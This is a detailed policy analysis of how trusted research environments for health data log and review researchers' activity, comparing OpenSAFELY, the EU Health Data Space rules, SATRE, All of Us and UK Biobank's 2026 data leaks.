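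Even these figures are optimistic, because viewers may not recognise the misuse they see. If they recognise it half the time, the chance of detection over ten sessions at a 1% sample falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. They may recognise something as ambiguous as Berg's scrolling less often than that.

### Alerts and targeted samples

Random sampling is inefficient because reviewers spend nearly all their time on innocent sessions. Automatic alerts can point them to the suspicious ones.

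Suppose the 9,500 hours consist of 4,750 two-hour sessions, ten of which involve misuse. In a random sample, about one session in 475 would contain misuse. Suppose also that a program flags 80% of the misuse sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 8 misuse sessions and 47 others, so about one flagged session in seven would contain misuse. Watching all 55 in full would take 3.2 people, slightly more than the 1% random sample would need. The chance of catching any given misuse session, if the viewer recognised it, would rise from 1% to 80%.

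Reviewers might not need to watch whole sessions either. If each alert had a timestamp and ten minutes of video around it were enough, reviewing 55 alerts a week would take a little over nine hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job.

These rates are invented, and the 80% is the most doubtful. A program could plausibly catch that share of breaches with a clear signature, such as copying files between project folders or logging in from an unapproved address. It would do much worse with Berg's scrolling. The program would flag misuse that looks just like ordinary research about as often as it flags ordinary research, which is 1% in this example, so its alerts would be no better at finding such misuse than picking sessions at random.

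Targeted sampling can help where no single event is suspicious enough for an alert. Reviewers could concentrate on new users, home sessions with especially sensitive data, or projects whose outputs no longer match the approved proposal. If they could identify a group that made up 5% of all sessions but contained 5 of the 10 misuse sessions, the same 2.7 viewers could watch a fifth of that group. The chance of including at least one misuse session would then be 67% instead of 9.6%.

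Targeted sampling only works if the reviewers are right about where the misuse is. It also leaves the other 95% of sessions unwatched, and a researcher who worked out the pattern could save the misuse for one of those. A service using targeted sampling would therefore have good reason to also review a small random sample, even though reviewers would rarely find anything in it.

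## OpenSAFELY's public log of code

Researchers using OpenSAFELY, a TRE for the records of general practices (GPs) in England, never open the records. They submit code, the platform runs it on the real data, and a public website lists the runs. OpenSAFELY therefore avoids much of the work of reviewing session recordings. A service that lets researchers view patient records has to find people to watch the recordings or leave most of them unwatched.

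The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford builds OpenSAFELY's software, and NHS England is legally responsible for the data. The platform covers 58 million full patient records, according to the Bennett Institute's *The past, present and future of OpenSAFELY*, a booklet with figures from 2024. The records stay in the data centres of TPP and EMIS (now called Optum), the two main suppliers of record systems to GP practices, and researchers send their code there.

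Earlier efforts to collect GP data centrally and send out copies worried the public so much that 3 million people opted out of research. Removing names would not have been enough to reassure them. As OpenSAFELY's technical summary points out, anyone misusing a complete set of NHS records could find a celebrity's record by searching for facts that are already public.

### From dummy data to a released table

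Suppose Anna Berg wants to repeat her study of heart admissions in OpenSAFELY, and NHS England approves the project. She writes the code on her own laptop, using a query language called ehrQL to select patients and columns, and R for the statistics. The software generates dummy data, random records with the same structure as the real ones, so she can test her code. She can look through these records freely, and nobody needs to record her doing so, because the patients are fictional.

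Berg divides the code into units called actions, such as extracting the dataset or running the regression. She uploads everything to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and submits a job request naming the actions she wants to run on real data. According to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site*, the server then creates an empty temporary directory, copies in her files, runs the job and saves the outputs she specified, along with log files. Berg can't see the patient data while this happens.

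Berg has to label each output in her code as highly or moderately sensitive. No researcher can open a highly sensitive file, such as the extracted table of patients, although later actions can use it. Berg can view moderately sensitive files, which should contain only aggregate results. The software withholds a file that is too large or has a column named "patient_id". OpenSAFELY's *Platform news* describes these checks as a way to catch accidental mislabelling, so they offer less protection against someone who mislabels a file on purpose.

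Berg views her results in Airlock, a web application that users open in a browser on a remote desktop (Bennett Institute, *Introducing Airlock*, 2025). OpenSAFELY therefore still uses a remote desktop, but the patient table is no longer available on it.

If Berg wants to publish a result, she explains what the file shows and what she has done to protect patients. Two trained checkers each mark the file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and both must approve it before release. By the time of the 2024 booklet, researchers had made 1,100 release requests, covering 12,700 outputs. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most checks take under 30 minutes and most requests come back in less than seven days.

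### What an outsider can learn about one project

Project 182, from King's College London, is a typical entry in the public log. OpenSAFELY's *Project #182* gives the approval date (10 December 2024), the study lead (James Galloway) and the purpose. The team wants to know how the pandemic changed the number of people newly diagnosed with long-term conditions between March 2015 and December 2024, by age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. A second public OpenSAFELY page, *Incidence of long-term conditions in England*, names Mark Russell as the other researcher and identifies the project's code repository.

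Each run has its own page. OpenSAFELY's *Job request* page for number 24442 shows a failed run of two actions, requested by Russell. The page for number 24448 shows a successful run of the same two actions, and the page for number 25045 shows a later run of a different pair of actions.

| Request | Version of the code | Actions requested | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24442 | a45a568 | generate_dataset_demographics_disease; run_baseline_data_disease | Failed | 4 h 33 min |
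| 24448 | 063dc01 | generate_dataset_demographics_disease; run_baseline_data_disease | Succeeded | 24 h 42 min |
| 25045 | 577f052 | generate_dataset; generate_dataset_demographics_disease | Succeeded | 7 h 36 min |

The version column is the most useful one for a reviewer. It gives a commit hash, a short code that identifies the exact state of every file in the repository at one moment. Anyone who can open the repository can look up 063dc01 and read the code that ran for those 24 hours, even if Russell has changed it since. The job page also links to a comparison showing which lines differ from the previous run.

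OpenSAFELY's *Event log* shows when runs started, to the second. On 8 September 2025, Russell started runs at 06:56:01 and 07:51:18 UTC, and both succeeded. Another run, started at 07:29:42 UTC the next morning, failed.

A patient who wondered what King's College was doing with GP records could therefore compare the approved purpose with the code. If the code extracted data unrelated to long-term conditions, the patient could ask why. The log would not show the numbers the run produced or which files Russell opened in Airlock. On why run 24442 failed, it would show only that a job had exited with an error.

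### Why code takes less time to review

The serial numbers on job requests give a rough idea of the workload. OpenSAFELY's *Logs* shows number 10447 on 25 July 2022 (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine page) and number 26302 on 16 June 2026 (Bennett Institute page). If the numbers run in sequence, researchers made about 78 requests a week. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each, reading only the changes since the previous run, would need about 20 hours a week.

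The 15 minutes per request is a guess, and the first version of a project's code would take much longer. But even at an hour per request, two or three people could read everything. Watching every hour of work in the ONS Secure Research Service would take about 271 people, on the assumptions used earlier. The ONS service is bigger, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the main reason for the gap is that a job request condenses days of work into a few changed lines.

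Text is also searchable. OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* lists commands that users must not run on real data, such as those that print the first ten rows of a table. A reviewer could search every repository for these commands in seconds and then discard the harmless matches.

OpenSAFELY's log is a complete record of the analysis, unlike a desktop log. The R console log did not record Berg scrolling through the spreadsheet, but in OpenSAFELY she has no spreadsheet program to open the patient file in, and her code can reach the data only through a submitted job. A reviewer who doesn't understand the code can also run it on dummy data to see what it does, which isn't possible with a video recording.

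Unlike a screen video, the code is safe to publish, because Berg wrote it without seeing any patient records. But a researcher who has seen a result in Airlock could type it into the next version of the code, so the developers are slightly too confident when they say they can be certain that code written this way discloses nothing.

### Gaps in the public record

The log is public immediately, but the code may not be. The technical summary says that code can stay private during development, and that researchers must publish it when they share their results, or at the latest 12 months after any of it first ran on patient data. The Bennett Institute's introduction to the platform is less precise. It says that researchers must put all code online through GitHub before it runs, which sounds like immediate publication. Until the code is published, an outsider can see that Berg ran something called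 "run_model" on a Tuesday morning but may not be able to read the code.

Public code may also go unread. The platform automatically checks each change to the code, but only that it runs without errors. The developers do not appear to publish figures on how many people outside a project read its code, or how often staff compare the code with the project's approved purpose.

Someone who does read the code may still not recognise what a line is for. Suppose Berg knows that her neighbour is 43, lives in a small town and takes an unusual combination of drugs. She writes one job that counts the patients who match, and finds only one. A second job counts how many of the matching patients have had a heart admission, which tells her whether her neighbour has had one. In a study of heart admissions by age and medication, both filters could look like ordinary research. Some OpenSAFELY tools replace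 counts of seven or fewer with zero by default, but researchers can switch this off when they need exact figures for a later step.

The log would still be useful if someone became suspicious. It would show Berg's name on two runs, with the times and exact filters, and she could hardly claim she had been checking for coding errors.

### Viewing results in Airlock

The public log doesn't cover Berg's work in Airlock, which is a separate activity. OpenSAFELY claims on its jobs website to log all activity that uses real patient data. Its *Data access policy* commits only to logging all operations "in public wherever possible". The agreement that users sign warns that activity, including access to data, may be logged, but doesn't specify whether this covers each file a researcher opens in Airlock.

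Most of what Berg can see there is aggregate, so a photograph of her screen would usually do much less harm than one of a patient table. But each job also produces a log file to help her find errors, and if her code prints some rows of the patient data, the file will contain those real rows, without names. The developers describe this as a rare accident.

In December 2025, OpenSAFELY reduced the disclosure risk by showing users only the end of each log file. Its *Truncated viewing of log files* (2025) gives the limit as 10 kilobytes, typically a few hundred lines. That is still enough space for about 200 patients' records, at one 50-character row per patient. The platform keeps the full file, and support staff can provide access to it in exceptional cases.

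OpenSAFELY otherwise relies on rules much like SecureLab's. Users must view unreleased results from within the UK, and may not write anything down or let anyone else see the screen. Two colleagues may discuss an unreleased result by phone if each is logged in and looking at it separately. These rules are harder to enforce than the ban on printing patient rows, because a print command appears in the code.

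### Whether the log has caught anyone

Nobody appears to have published a case in which staff, another researcher or a patient used the public log to find misuse or work outside a project's approved scope. OpenSAFELY's *Incident Management Policy* covers near misses as well as breaches, so staff presumably have incidents to count, but there seems to be no public total.

The absence of reports is weak evidence of good behaviour, because there would also be no reports if nobody read the log. The developers could easily test whether people check it by planting a job with a filter that clearly falls outside its project's purpose and seeing whether anyone reports it.

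Ben Goldacre, who directs the Bennett Institute, sees the log partly as a deterrent. In IEEE Spectrum's *How to Protect Privacy While Mining Millions of Patient Records*, he says nobody could get away with using the platform to stalk a former partner, because it logs every query. Ayday, an outside expert in the same article, calls the logging a good approach but suggests also adding random noise to the results. Noise would help with Berg's neighbour, because she could no longer trust a count of one.

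"Nobody could get away with it" is true only if someone reads the published code. Still, publication probably deters better than a private recording that staff rarely watch. Berg might guess that SecureLab's staff are too busy to review her session, but she can't rule out a rival, a journalist or a suspicious neighbour reading her code. The penalties are also serious, because access stops as soon as OpenSAFELY starts investigating a possible breach, and the whole research team or organisation can lose access if the breach is confirmed.

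The log has also helped OpenSAFELY win support. The British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and the privacy campaigners medConfidential objected to earlier plans for national GP data, but all have backed OpenSAFELY. The log is probably only part of the reason, because they also wanted the data to stay where it was.

### Use and delays since the 2025 Directions

Until 2025, researchers could use OpenSAFELY only for questions about COVID-19. In June 2025, the government extended its use to research, clinical audit, service evaluation and health surveillance on any topic, according to *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025). Projects on health policy and planning need separate agreement from the government, NHS England and the GPs' representatives. The wider service is a pilot that runs until 31 March 2027. Gray lists the published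 record of user activity and code among the pilot's privacy safeguards.

Applications for other topics opened in February 2026, with a deadline of 30 April and decisions promised by 31 May (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY news*, 2026). NHS England now charges £25,000 per project, which a large university can afford more easily than a doctoral student can.

By December 2025, NHS England had approved 200 COVID-19 projects, which had led to over 90 research papers, according to *OpenSAFELY* (2025), a leaflet about the service. The longest delays have come from legal and commercial arrangements. In July 2024, the service effectively closed while the developers worked out how to respect the wishes of patients who had opted out and then moved to another GP practice, and NHS England finalised its agreements with the suppliers. It reopened at TPP in August. In January 2026, Optum's half was closed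 because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding, so new projects could not access all 58 million records. That half may have been closed since July 2024.

The evidence that researchers are satisfied is mostly testimonials that the Bennett Institute has published. In one, a user praised her co-pilot, the experienced researcher who helps a newcomer through a first project. The need for co-pilots suggests that the method is hard to learn.

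### The case for interactive access

The developers argue that working without seeing the data is good for science, because it encourages researchers to start from a hypothesis and discourages mid-study changes that could bias the results. This argument is persuasive for a study like Project 182, which fixed its question and time periods in advance, but less so when a researcher is trying to find out what the data contain.

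When Berg scrolled through her spreadsheet at 10:06, she might have noticed that one clinic had entered patients' weights in pounds. Dummy data are random and won't contain that mistake. She could write a job to count implausible weights, but she would first have to suspect a problem with the weights. People often find errors like this by noticing something odd in a few real rows.

Each question also takes longer. Jobs wait in a shared queue, and many fail. Of the 25 runs in the event log between 4 and 12 September 2025, 11 had failed, 13 had succeeded and one was still running. Some failures were minor, such as one where 222 of 224 jobs succeeded. An early group of 50 projects made over 10,000 job requests, or about 200 each. This suggests that researchers do explore by trial and error, but every attempt goes through the server.

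The same 25 entries include projects on how GPs record pathology tests, how completely the database records deaths, and how it captures follow-up appointments. Researchers can evidently investigate data quality through code alone. But these are formal projects, each with its own approval, and a researcher with a desktop might have answered some of the simpler questions in an afternoon.

Some work may not fit the platform. Since 2024, OpenSAFELY has restricted machine-learning methods, partly because it can't pay for the computing and partly because, according to its developers, nobody has worked out how to check the outputs for private information.

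As a compromise, OpenSAFELY could let an approved researcher view a small random sample of real rows in a recorded session and require submitted code for everything else. Staff would have perhaps half an hour of video to review per project. The developers would probably object that even a few rows without names can identify someone. Patients who accepted OpenSAFELY because researchers don't see their records might also reasonably feel misled.

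## The logging duty in the European Health Data Space

OSSDIP, SecureLab and OpenSAFELY record different things because each operator chose what to record. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS), limits that choice for health data in the European Union. The EHDS is a common framework for using and sharing health records. Its rules on "secondary use" cover research, policy-making and other purposes beyond a patient's own care. Article 73 allows researchers to work on individual patients' records only in a secure processing environment, the law's term for a TRE, and requires the environment to keep logs.

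To get her 5,000 hospital records under these rules, Anna Berg would apply to a health data access body, the national authority that decides on such requests. If it approved her study, it would issue a data permit naming the purpose, the data and the people who may work on them. Under the Regulation as adopted in 2025, the main rules on secondary use start to apply in March 2029.

### What Article 73 requires

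The logging duty comes from a single clause, which *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) quotes as requiring "identifiable logs of access to and activities in the secure processing environment". "Identifiable" means that each entry must be traceable to a person. Another clause requires individual and unique user identities, so Berg's research group could not share an account.

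The clause requires the operator to keep logs of access for at least one year, and logs in general for as long as it takes to verify and audit the processing. As worded, the one-year minimum covers the record of Berg's login but not a record of the commands she ran. Lehväslaiho and colleagues are inconsistent about this. One of their requirements applies the one-year minimum to all logs, while a more detailed one applies it only to logs of user access and recommends five years.

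Article 73 does not mention screen video, keystrokes or commands, and it does not set how often anyone must read the logs. The definition of a secure processing environment in the EU's 2022 Data Governance Act is slightly more specific. Under that definition, the provider should be able to supervise all processing, including the display of data. But an operator can supervise the display of data, such as when Berg scrolls through her spreadsheet at 10:06, without recording it.

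Screen video might also conflict with the Regulation's deletion rule. The operator must delete the health data within six months of the permit's expiry, and Lehväslaiho and colleagues take this to include backups and redundant copies. If a video of Berg's scrolling counts as a copy and she logged in on the permit's last day, the operator would have to delete the video within six months but keep the login entry for twelve months.

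The access body must also ensure regular audits of the environment, including some by third parties, and correct any weaknesses they reveal. The law does not define "regular", but the Commission can supply this kind of detail through binding implementing acts.

### The TEHDAS2 specification

TEHDAS2 is an EU-funded project that prepares guidance for the new system. It released its first draft of detailed rules, *M7.4 Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2025), for public consultation in September 2025. The final version is dated 24 February 2026, and the project's results page, *WP7 Safe and secure processing*, lists its publication date as 5 June 2026. Both versions were meant to inform the Commission's implementing act.

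TEHDAS2 describes the final specification as non-binding, so "mandatory" in it means only that something is required to meet the specification. The specification may still affect how people build these systems. Health-RI's *Vereisten van beveilige verwerkingsomgevingen*, a Dutch page of requirements for secure environments, used the draft as a benchmark for specifying its own components.

These are the main requirements on logging, monitoring and alerts in the final version:

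| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| Log logins, access to health data, imports, exports, and administrators' changes to access rights or data availability | Mandatory |
| Identify the person behind every log entry | Mandatory |
| Protect logs against unauthorised access and tampering | Mandatory |
| Keep access logs for one year | Mandatory (five years recommended) |
| Log every remote desktop session, including actions performed in it | Mandatory |
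| Monitor service use, failures and performance, with alerts for anomalies | Mandatory |
| Hold a full internal audit every year and an external audit every three years | Mandatory |
| Be able to halt access promptly on finding misuse or a breach | Mandatory |
| Warn the access body within 24 hours of detecting an incident, send details within 72 hours and a final report within a month | Recommended |

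Some of these would improve on current practice. The specification also requires idle sessions to end automatically, so Berg's session wouldn't stay open indefinitely if she shut her laptop.

Other requirements are weaker than they look. The alerts cover service use, failures, performance and availability, so an operator could meet that requirement with a program that detects when a server goes down. No alert is required when a researcher opens data in an unusual way. The rule on tampering doesn't specify how to stop an administrator who has legitimate access to the logs. OSSDIP uses append-only storage and two separate administrators for this.

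The specification also requires surprisingly little monitoring of the access body's own staff. They combine records from several hospitals and remove identifying details before Berg receives anything, so they handle more revealing data than she does. Lehväslaiho and colleagues call the staff's work the "trusting" use case and Berg's the "distrusting" use case. They subject the trusting use case to general monitoring of access "but nothing more". OSSDIP, by contrast, has a dedicated machine to record what the database administrator does with the full dataset.

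### The argument over recording every action

Lehväslaiho and colleagues acknowledge that the legislation stresses recording all user actions, but argue in an annex that this would be a mistake. They would have operators log who enters the environment and what goes in and out, but leave most of what researchers do inside it unrecorded.

They object first that such logging severely violates the privacy of researchers whose credentials the authorities have already checked. They also argue that logging every action would produce huge volumes of data that are costly to store and hard to analyse, and that graphical programs can do almost anything with data in memory without leaving a useful trace. According to the annex, very few existing services are known to keep such logs.

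The objection about graphical programs is correct for text logs, such as Berg's R console log, but not for screen video.

The objection about volume depends on what the operator records. If each of Berg's forty lines of R has 50 characters, the batch is about 2 kilobytes. If she ran a hundred batches of that size every working day, a 220-day year would produce about 44 megabytes of code, which takes up little space and is easy to search. The objection is much stronger against screen video and logs of every mouse click and window event, which are far larger.

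Many respondents to the consultation were also worried about the burden. The draft received 80 responses from 13 countries, mostly from public bodies and research organisations. Some described requirements, especially exhaustive logging, as infeasible or too expensive, and raised concerns about privacy. In response, the final version specifies a minimum scope for logging and requires operators to avoid collecting detailed data on user behaviour that they don't need for audits or for detecting misuse.

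This seems inconsistent with the requirement to log the actions performed in every remote desktop session. An operator reading one passage might record all of Berg's commands, while an operator reading the other might record only that she logged in and opened the patient file, and both could claim to follow the specification.

The minimal version may also not comply with the law. The logs are meant for verifying and auditing "all processing operations", which include running a regression. An auditor could not tell from a log of logins and exports whether Berg had kept to her permit, unless she tried to export an unapproved result.

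As an alternative, Lehväslaiho and colleagues would check exports more thoroughly and keep every exported file for a long time, so that someone can re-examine it if suspicion arises. This would work well for problems such as two tables that reveal a patient when one is subtracted from the other, but it would not help if Berg looked up a neighbour's record and remembered it.

The drafters also warn that excessive security irritates researchers, who may then start copying details from the screen instead of using the official route. This is plausible, but they present it as expert opinion, not as a measured effect. Several of them work for organisations that run such environments, including CSC in Finland and the Health Data Hub in France, so they know first-hand what logging costs, and their organisations might have to pay for it.

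Services that accept queries could avoid much of the dispute because they can record each question and answer exactly, much as OpenSAFELY records its jobs. The specification recommends offering this type of interface alongside the remote desktop. It requires any operator that does so to log all requests, responses and errors, so the most complete logging duty applies to the type of access that is easiest to log.

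### SATRE and the Dundee scores

British TREs have no equivalent law. SATRE, the voluntary specification, only recommends recording who opened which dataset, whereas Article 73 would require a log of access with names. SATRE's *Health Informatics Centre Trusted Research Environment (HIC-TRE), University of Dundee* gives one operator's own score, from 0 to 2, for every SATRE item. Dundee runs a remote desktop TRE in the cloud.

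| SATRE item | Status | Dundee's score | Dundee's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the organisation against its standards | Mandatory | 2 | Names three standards |
| Give each person a separate account | Mandatory | 2 | User agreement forbids sharing |
| Record usage data, such as the number of users and projects | Mandatory | 2 | Asset management under ISO 27001 |
| Record which datasets people access, when, and who they are | Recommended | 1 | Real-time logging would improve this |
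| Log changes to input data | Recommended | 0 | None |
| Publish details of incidents and near misses | Recommended | 0 | None |

Dundee gives itself full marks on the mandatory items in this table but lower marks on the recommended ones, which include the two most useful for an investigation. A hospital asking whether Berg had opened its file would have to rely on a record that Dundee thinks needs improvement.

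No item in SATRE requires anyone to review users' logs. The mandatory audit concerns the organisation's compliance with its standards. Operators must track and resolve incidents, but only after someone has noticed one. SATRE doesn't set a retention period. Under SATRE, operators should archive log data when a project ends, as part of a standard closing process. Dundee admits that its closing process is "not always followed exactly".

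The scores make the evidence look stronger than it is. In 19 places, Dundee's entire answer is the same list of three standards: ISO 27001, the Scottish Safe Haven charter and the NHS's data security toolkit (DSPT). These show that the organisation follows recognised security rules, but an outsider can't learn from them what any particular log contains or who last opened it.

Still, the low scores make the assessment more credible, because an operator that wanted only to look good would be unlikely to publish a zero for logging changes to data or write that one dedicated person isn't enough for information governance. Dundee also scores 0 on SATRE's optional model in which researchers submit code and never see the data, commenting "we're not OpenSAFELY". It has no plans to change this, so its researchers will continue to view data directly and the access log will remain important.

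### Who has to read the logs

The EHDS rules give several people a reason to look at the logs but don't require any of them to review a set number of sessions. Lehväslaiho and colleagues expect the operator to do the basic monitoring, judge how serious an incident is and pass significant findings to the access body, which is legally responsible for investigating. They want the implementing act to settle this division of work, because otherwise each operator and access body would have to negotiate its own.

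The specification comes closest to requiring log review where it explains why operators must retain logs. There it cites ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard for security controls, under which staff should regularly review logs for anomalies or unauthorised access. The requirement itself mentions only keeping the logs available for audits or investigations. A lenient auditor might therefore accept well-protected logs that nobody reads, although a stricter one might expect evidence of regular review.

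An auditor can ask for the log entries from a chosen date, test whether each one can be traced to a named person, try to alter an old entry, and ask staff for a record of their last review. Under the specification, internal auditors must be independent of the work they examine. They audit the operator's security management and controls, not whether Berg misused her data. If the operator never logged her commands, the auditors can't check them.

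Access logs can also be deleted before an external auditor sees them. If one visits in December 2029 and Berg looks up her neighbour a month later, an operator that keeps logs for the minimum of one year could delete the entry in January 2031. The next external audit might not take place until December 2032, when the operator would have logs for only the last 12 of the 36 months since the previous visit. An internal auditor could have examined the entry before it was deleted. Keeping logs for five years, as the specification recommends, would cover the whole period between the two external audits. There is also a good legal argument for keeping them longer than a year, since they must by law be kept for as long as they are needed for an audit.

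Few duties take effect if nobody reviews the logs. The 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when someone detects it, and the duty to halt access applies once someone has identified misuse. An operator that never reads its logs therefore has fewer incidents to report than one that checks them. The access body must correct weaknesses that an audit identifies, so a failure to read the logs leads to action only if the auditor treats it as a weakness.

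Access bodies may also lack the staff to review logs. Lehväslaiho and colleagues cite a CSC colleague's estimate that EU countries would need 10,000 people to process applications by hand at the rate Finland's permit authority managed in 2024. They use the estimate to argue for automation, but it also suggests that log review will compete for staff time with a large queue of permit applications.

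The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the European Health Data Space* (2025) also lets patients check who has used their records for their own care. Its recitals, the introductory passages that set out its aims, state that patients should be able to see who accessed their records, when, and which data were opened, and to receive automatic notifications. A patient who sees an unfamiliar name has a strong reason to ask about it. This would be hard to copy for research, where a researcher might open a single file on 5,000 people. The access log would show only that she opened the file, so notifying all 5,000 would not tell them whose records she had read.

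The public may get some figures from the activity reports that each access body must publish every two years. These reports must include information on the body's audits of researchers and on whether the secure environments meet the applicable requirements. If the implementing act also required them to include the number of sessions reviewed and what the reviewers found, it would be much harder to hide that nobody was reading the logs.

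## Monitoring and data leaks at All of Us and UK Biobank

TEHDAS2's reporting deadline depends on detection, which has worked very differently on two large cloud platforms. The Researcher Workbench of All of Us, a health study run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), raises an alert when an unusually large amount of data leaves it. UK Biobank, a British charity, also had some monitoring of downloads, but it learned from a stranger's email in April 2026 that its data was for sale in China.

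UK Biobank holds health records, questionnaires, scans and genetic data from half a million volunteers. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used it, according to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026). All of Us and UK Biobank both let researchers open participant-level data (tables with one row per person), so they can't avoid the problem of reviewing logs the way OpenSAFELY does.

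### Outbound-data alerts at All of Us

Researchers on the Workbench may take out summary results but not participant-level data, even as screenshots. The All of Us Research Program's *Egress Alert Policy* describes what happens when the platform detects a possible breach of this rule (egress is the movement of data out of the secure environment). The most common trigger is an attempted download, accidental or deliberate. Other triggers include a very large query result, a long error message, a permitted summary file above the size limit, and an oversized notebook (a file that combines code with its output).

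Displaying a table can count as data leaving the Workbench, which Anna Berg would use through her web browser. A remote desktop would send her a picture of the table, but a notebook sends her browser the text itself, which she could save. A system that measures outgoing data probably can't distinguish displaying the table from downloading it.

If a researcher runs a query that returns far more rows than she expected, the platform shuts down her virtual machine and staff email her a form. They ask whether she was active at the time of the alert, what she was doing, and whether any data reached her own device. If it did, they ask how much, how fast, by what method and under which column headings. They may also ask for her database query to check it against the platform's logs. If the volume was high, the platform automatically suspends her account until the security team has reviewed her answers.

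This is a good use of an activity log because staff can check Berg's story against a few entries. The policy shows that the platform logs queries, but it doesn't list everything else that the platform records.

The form also suggests that the shutdown doesn't always come in time, because otherwise staff wouldn't need to ask how much Berg had downloaded. Digital Health Insights reports that auditors from a US government inspector general started a forbidden download of participant-level data by ticking a confirmation box. A box like that might stop an honest researcher from making a mistake, but All of Us would have had to rely on the alert to catch a dishonest one.

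### Choosing a limit

All of Us doesn't publish the volume that triggers an alert or the period over which the platform measures it. Keeping these numbers secret makes sense because a thief who knew both could stay below the limit.

Some invented limits show how much the choice of limit matters. At 50 characters a row, Berg's table of 5,000 patients is 250 kilobytes, a table of 500,000 people is 25 megabytes, and a harmless summary file from a genetic study, with one row for each of 10 million variants, is 500 megabytes. A limit of 100 megabytes an hour would stop only the harmless file. A limit of 10 megabytes an hour would also stop the table of 500,000 people, unless the thief took it in three parts over three hours. Adding a weekly limit would help with that, but it would also flag more honest researchers. A limit low enough to catch Berg's table would interrupt almost everyone's work.

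Volume limits therefore suit very large files, such as whole genomes or the weights of an AI model, much better than small tables.

All of Us grants temporary exemptions for harmless large files. According to the All of Us Research Program's *Large Download Requests*, researchers must describe the data and confirm that it contains nothing at participant level. Approved researchers then have a limited time to download it. Because the alert is least likely to catch a false confirmation during this period, the confirmation matters most then.

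All of Us also advises researchers who keep triggering alerts by accident, for example to split their work into smaller stages and use smaller subsets of the data. This is sensible advice, but someone stealing data could use much the same methods to avoid an alert.

All of Us does not appear to publish how many alerts it raises, how many are false, or how many researchers it has suspended. The long list of innocent triggers suggests that false alarms are fairly common.

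### Checking workspaces against their stated purpose

Each project on the Workbench has its own workspace, and researchers have to write a research use statement to create one, according to a guide from Nova Southeastern University. The All of Us Research Program makes workspace descriptions public and searchable for auditing. It also allows only one account per institutional email address, to make oversight easier.

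Outsiders can read a study's description but not the queries, so the description is a much weaker check than OpenSAFELY's published code. If Berg did something other than the study she had described, they could not tell from her description. Staff could compare it with her logged queries, but All of Us does not appear to publish how many workspaces they audit, how they choose them or how many violations they find.

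The programme also relies on researchers to report problems. Relias Media's *NIH Marshalling Data Defenses for All of Us Project*, an older article, describes a rule that researchers must tell the programme's Resource Access Board within 24 hours of learning of a use or disclosure that endangers participants' privacy. Such reports could reveal accidents that volume alerts would miss, but only if researchers notice them.

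### UK Biobank's download rules

Approved researchers had permission to remove much of the data that UK Biobank no longer controls. Until 2024, they could download participant-level data to their own computers, where the platform could not monitor its use. The monitoring can therefore be judged only by data taken out of the platform against the rules. The dates in this table come from the report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June, after its Oversight Committee investigated the sale listings.

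| Period | What researchers could download | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to September 2021 | De-identified participant data | A contract to keep it secure and delete it after the project |
| September 2021 to mid-2024 | The same, except whole genome sequences | A technical block on downloading the sequences |
| August 2024 to April 2026 | Their own results, plus participant data for those with an exemption | A technical block on all files supplied by UK Biobank |
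| From 23 April 2026 | Nothing | Platform closed |

The block introduced in 2024 applied only to the files UK Biobank supplied. Researchers had to be able to take out their results, so they could download files they had created themselves without anyone checking the contents. Berg could open a protected table, save an altered copy as "results" and download it. Only the rules and some compulsory training discouraged her from doing this. The Croatian news report *Zdravstveni podaci pola milijuna Britanaca ponuđeni na prodaju na kineskoj Alibabi*, published by tportal, therefore slightly overstates the problem in saying that there was no technical block, since one existed but was easy to get round.

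DNAnexus, UK Biobank's partner in creating the platform (Borfitz, 2024, *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing*), monitors its use. It alerts UK Biobank to suspicious activity, including unusual downloads, but only after it has happened. UK Biobank's report doesn't explain what counts as unusual or list what the logs contain. It credits past alerts with prompting security improvements such as multi-factor authentication, but doesn't describe what triggered them.

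UK Biobank also checks publications against each project's approved purpose, and their authors against the list of registered researchers. This could reveal an unapproved study, but someone selling the data has no reason to publish a paper.

### Participant data on GitHub

In March 2026, The Guardian reported that researchers had exposed UK Biobank data online dozens of times. Journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers had included data files by mistake when they posted their code to GitHub. Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*, a Polish account of the investigation, describes one file with hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people, along with each person's sex and month and year of birth.

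The Next Web reports that UK Biobank had already sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 asking for data to be removed. GitHub took down hundreds of repositories, according to UK Biobank, but some of the material stayed available for a long time in other archives or copies. There appears to be no dated public list of the postings, so it isn't possible to tell how long each one was online before anyone noticed.

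UK Biobank attributes the postings mainly to data that researchers had downloaded under the older rules. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before August 2024, and about 700 had not confirmed deleting it after their agreements ended. If Berg had downloaded a table in 2019 and posted it from her university computer in 2025, the platform would have had no record of it. UK Biobank acknowledges that some institutions may also have downloaded participant data from the platform against the rules, so some of the exposed data may have come from there.

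The response has therefore focused on finding and deleting old copies. UK Biobank plans to audit deletions, and its chief executive warned researchers in a notice, *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), that posting participant data is a material breach of contract and will lead to sanctions. Around 1,200 projects still legitimately held downloaded data in April 2026, and all are due to end by April 2027.

### The sale listings of April 2026

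On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participant data. A second anonymous email led to a fourth case.

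| Institution | What was on offer | Reported route | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
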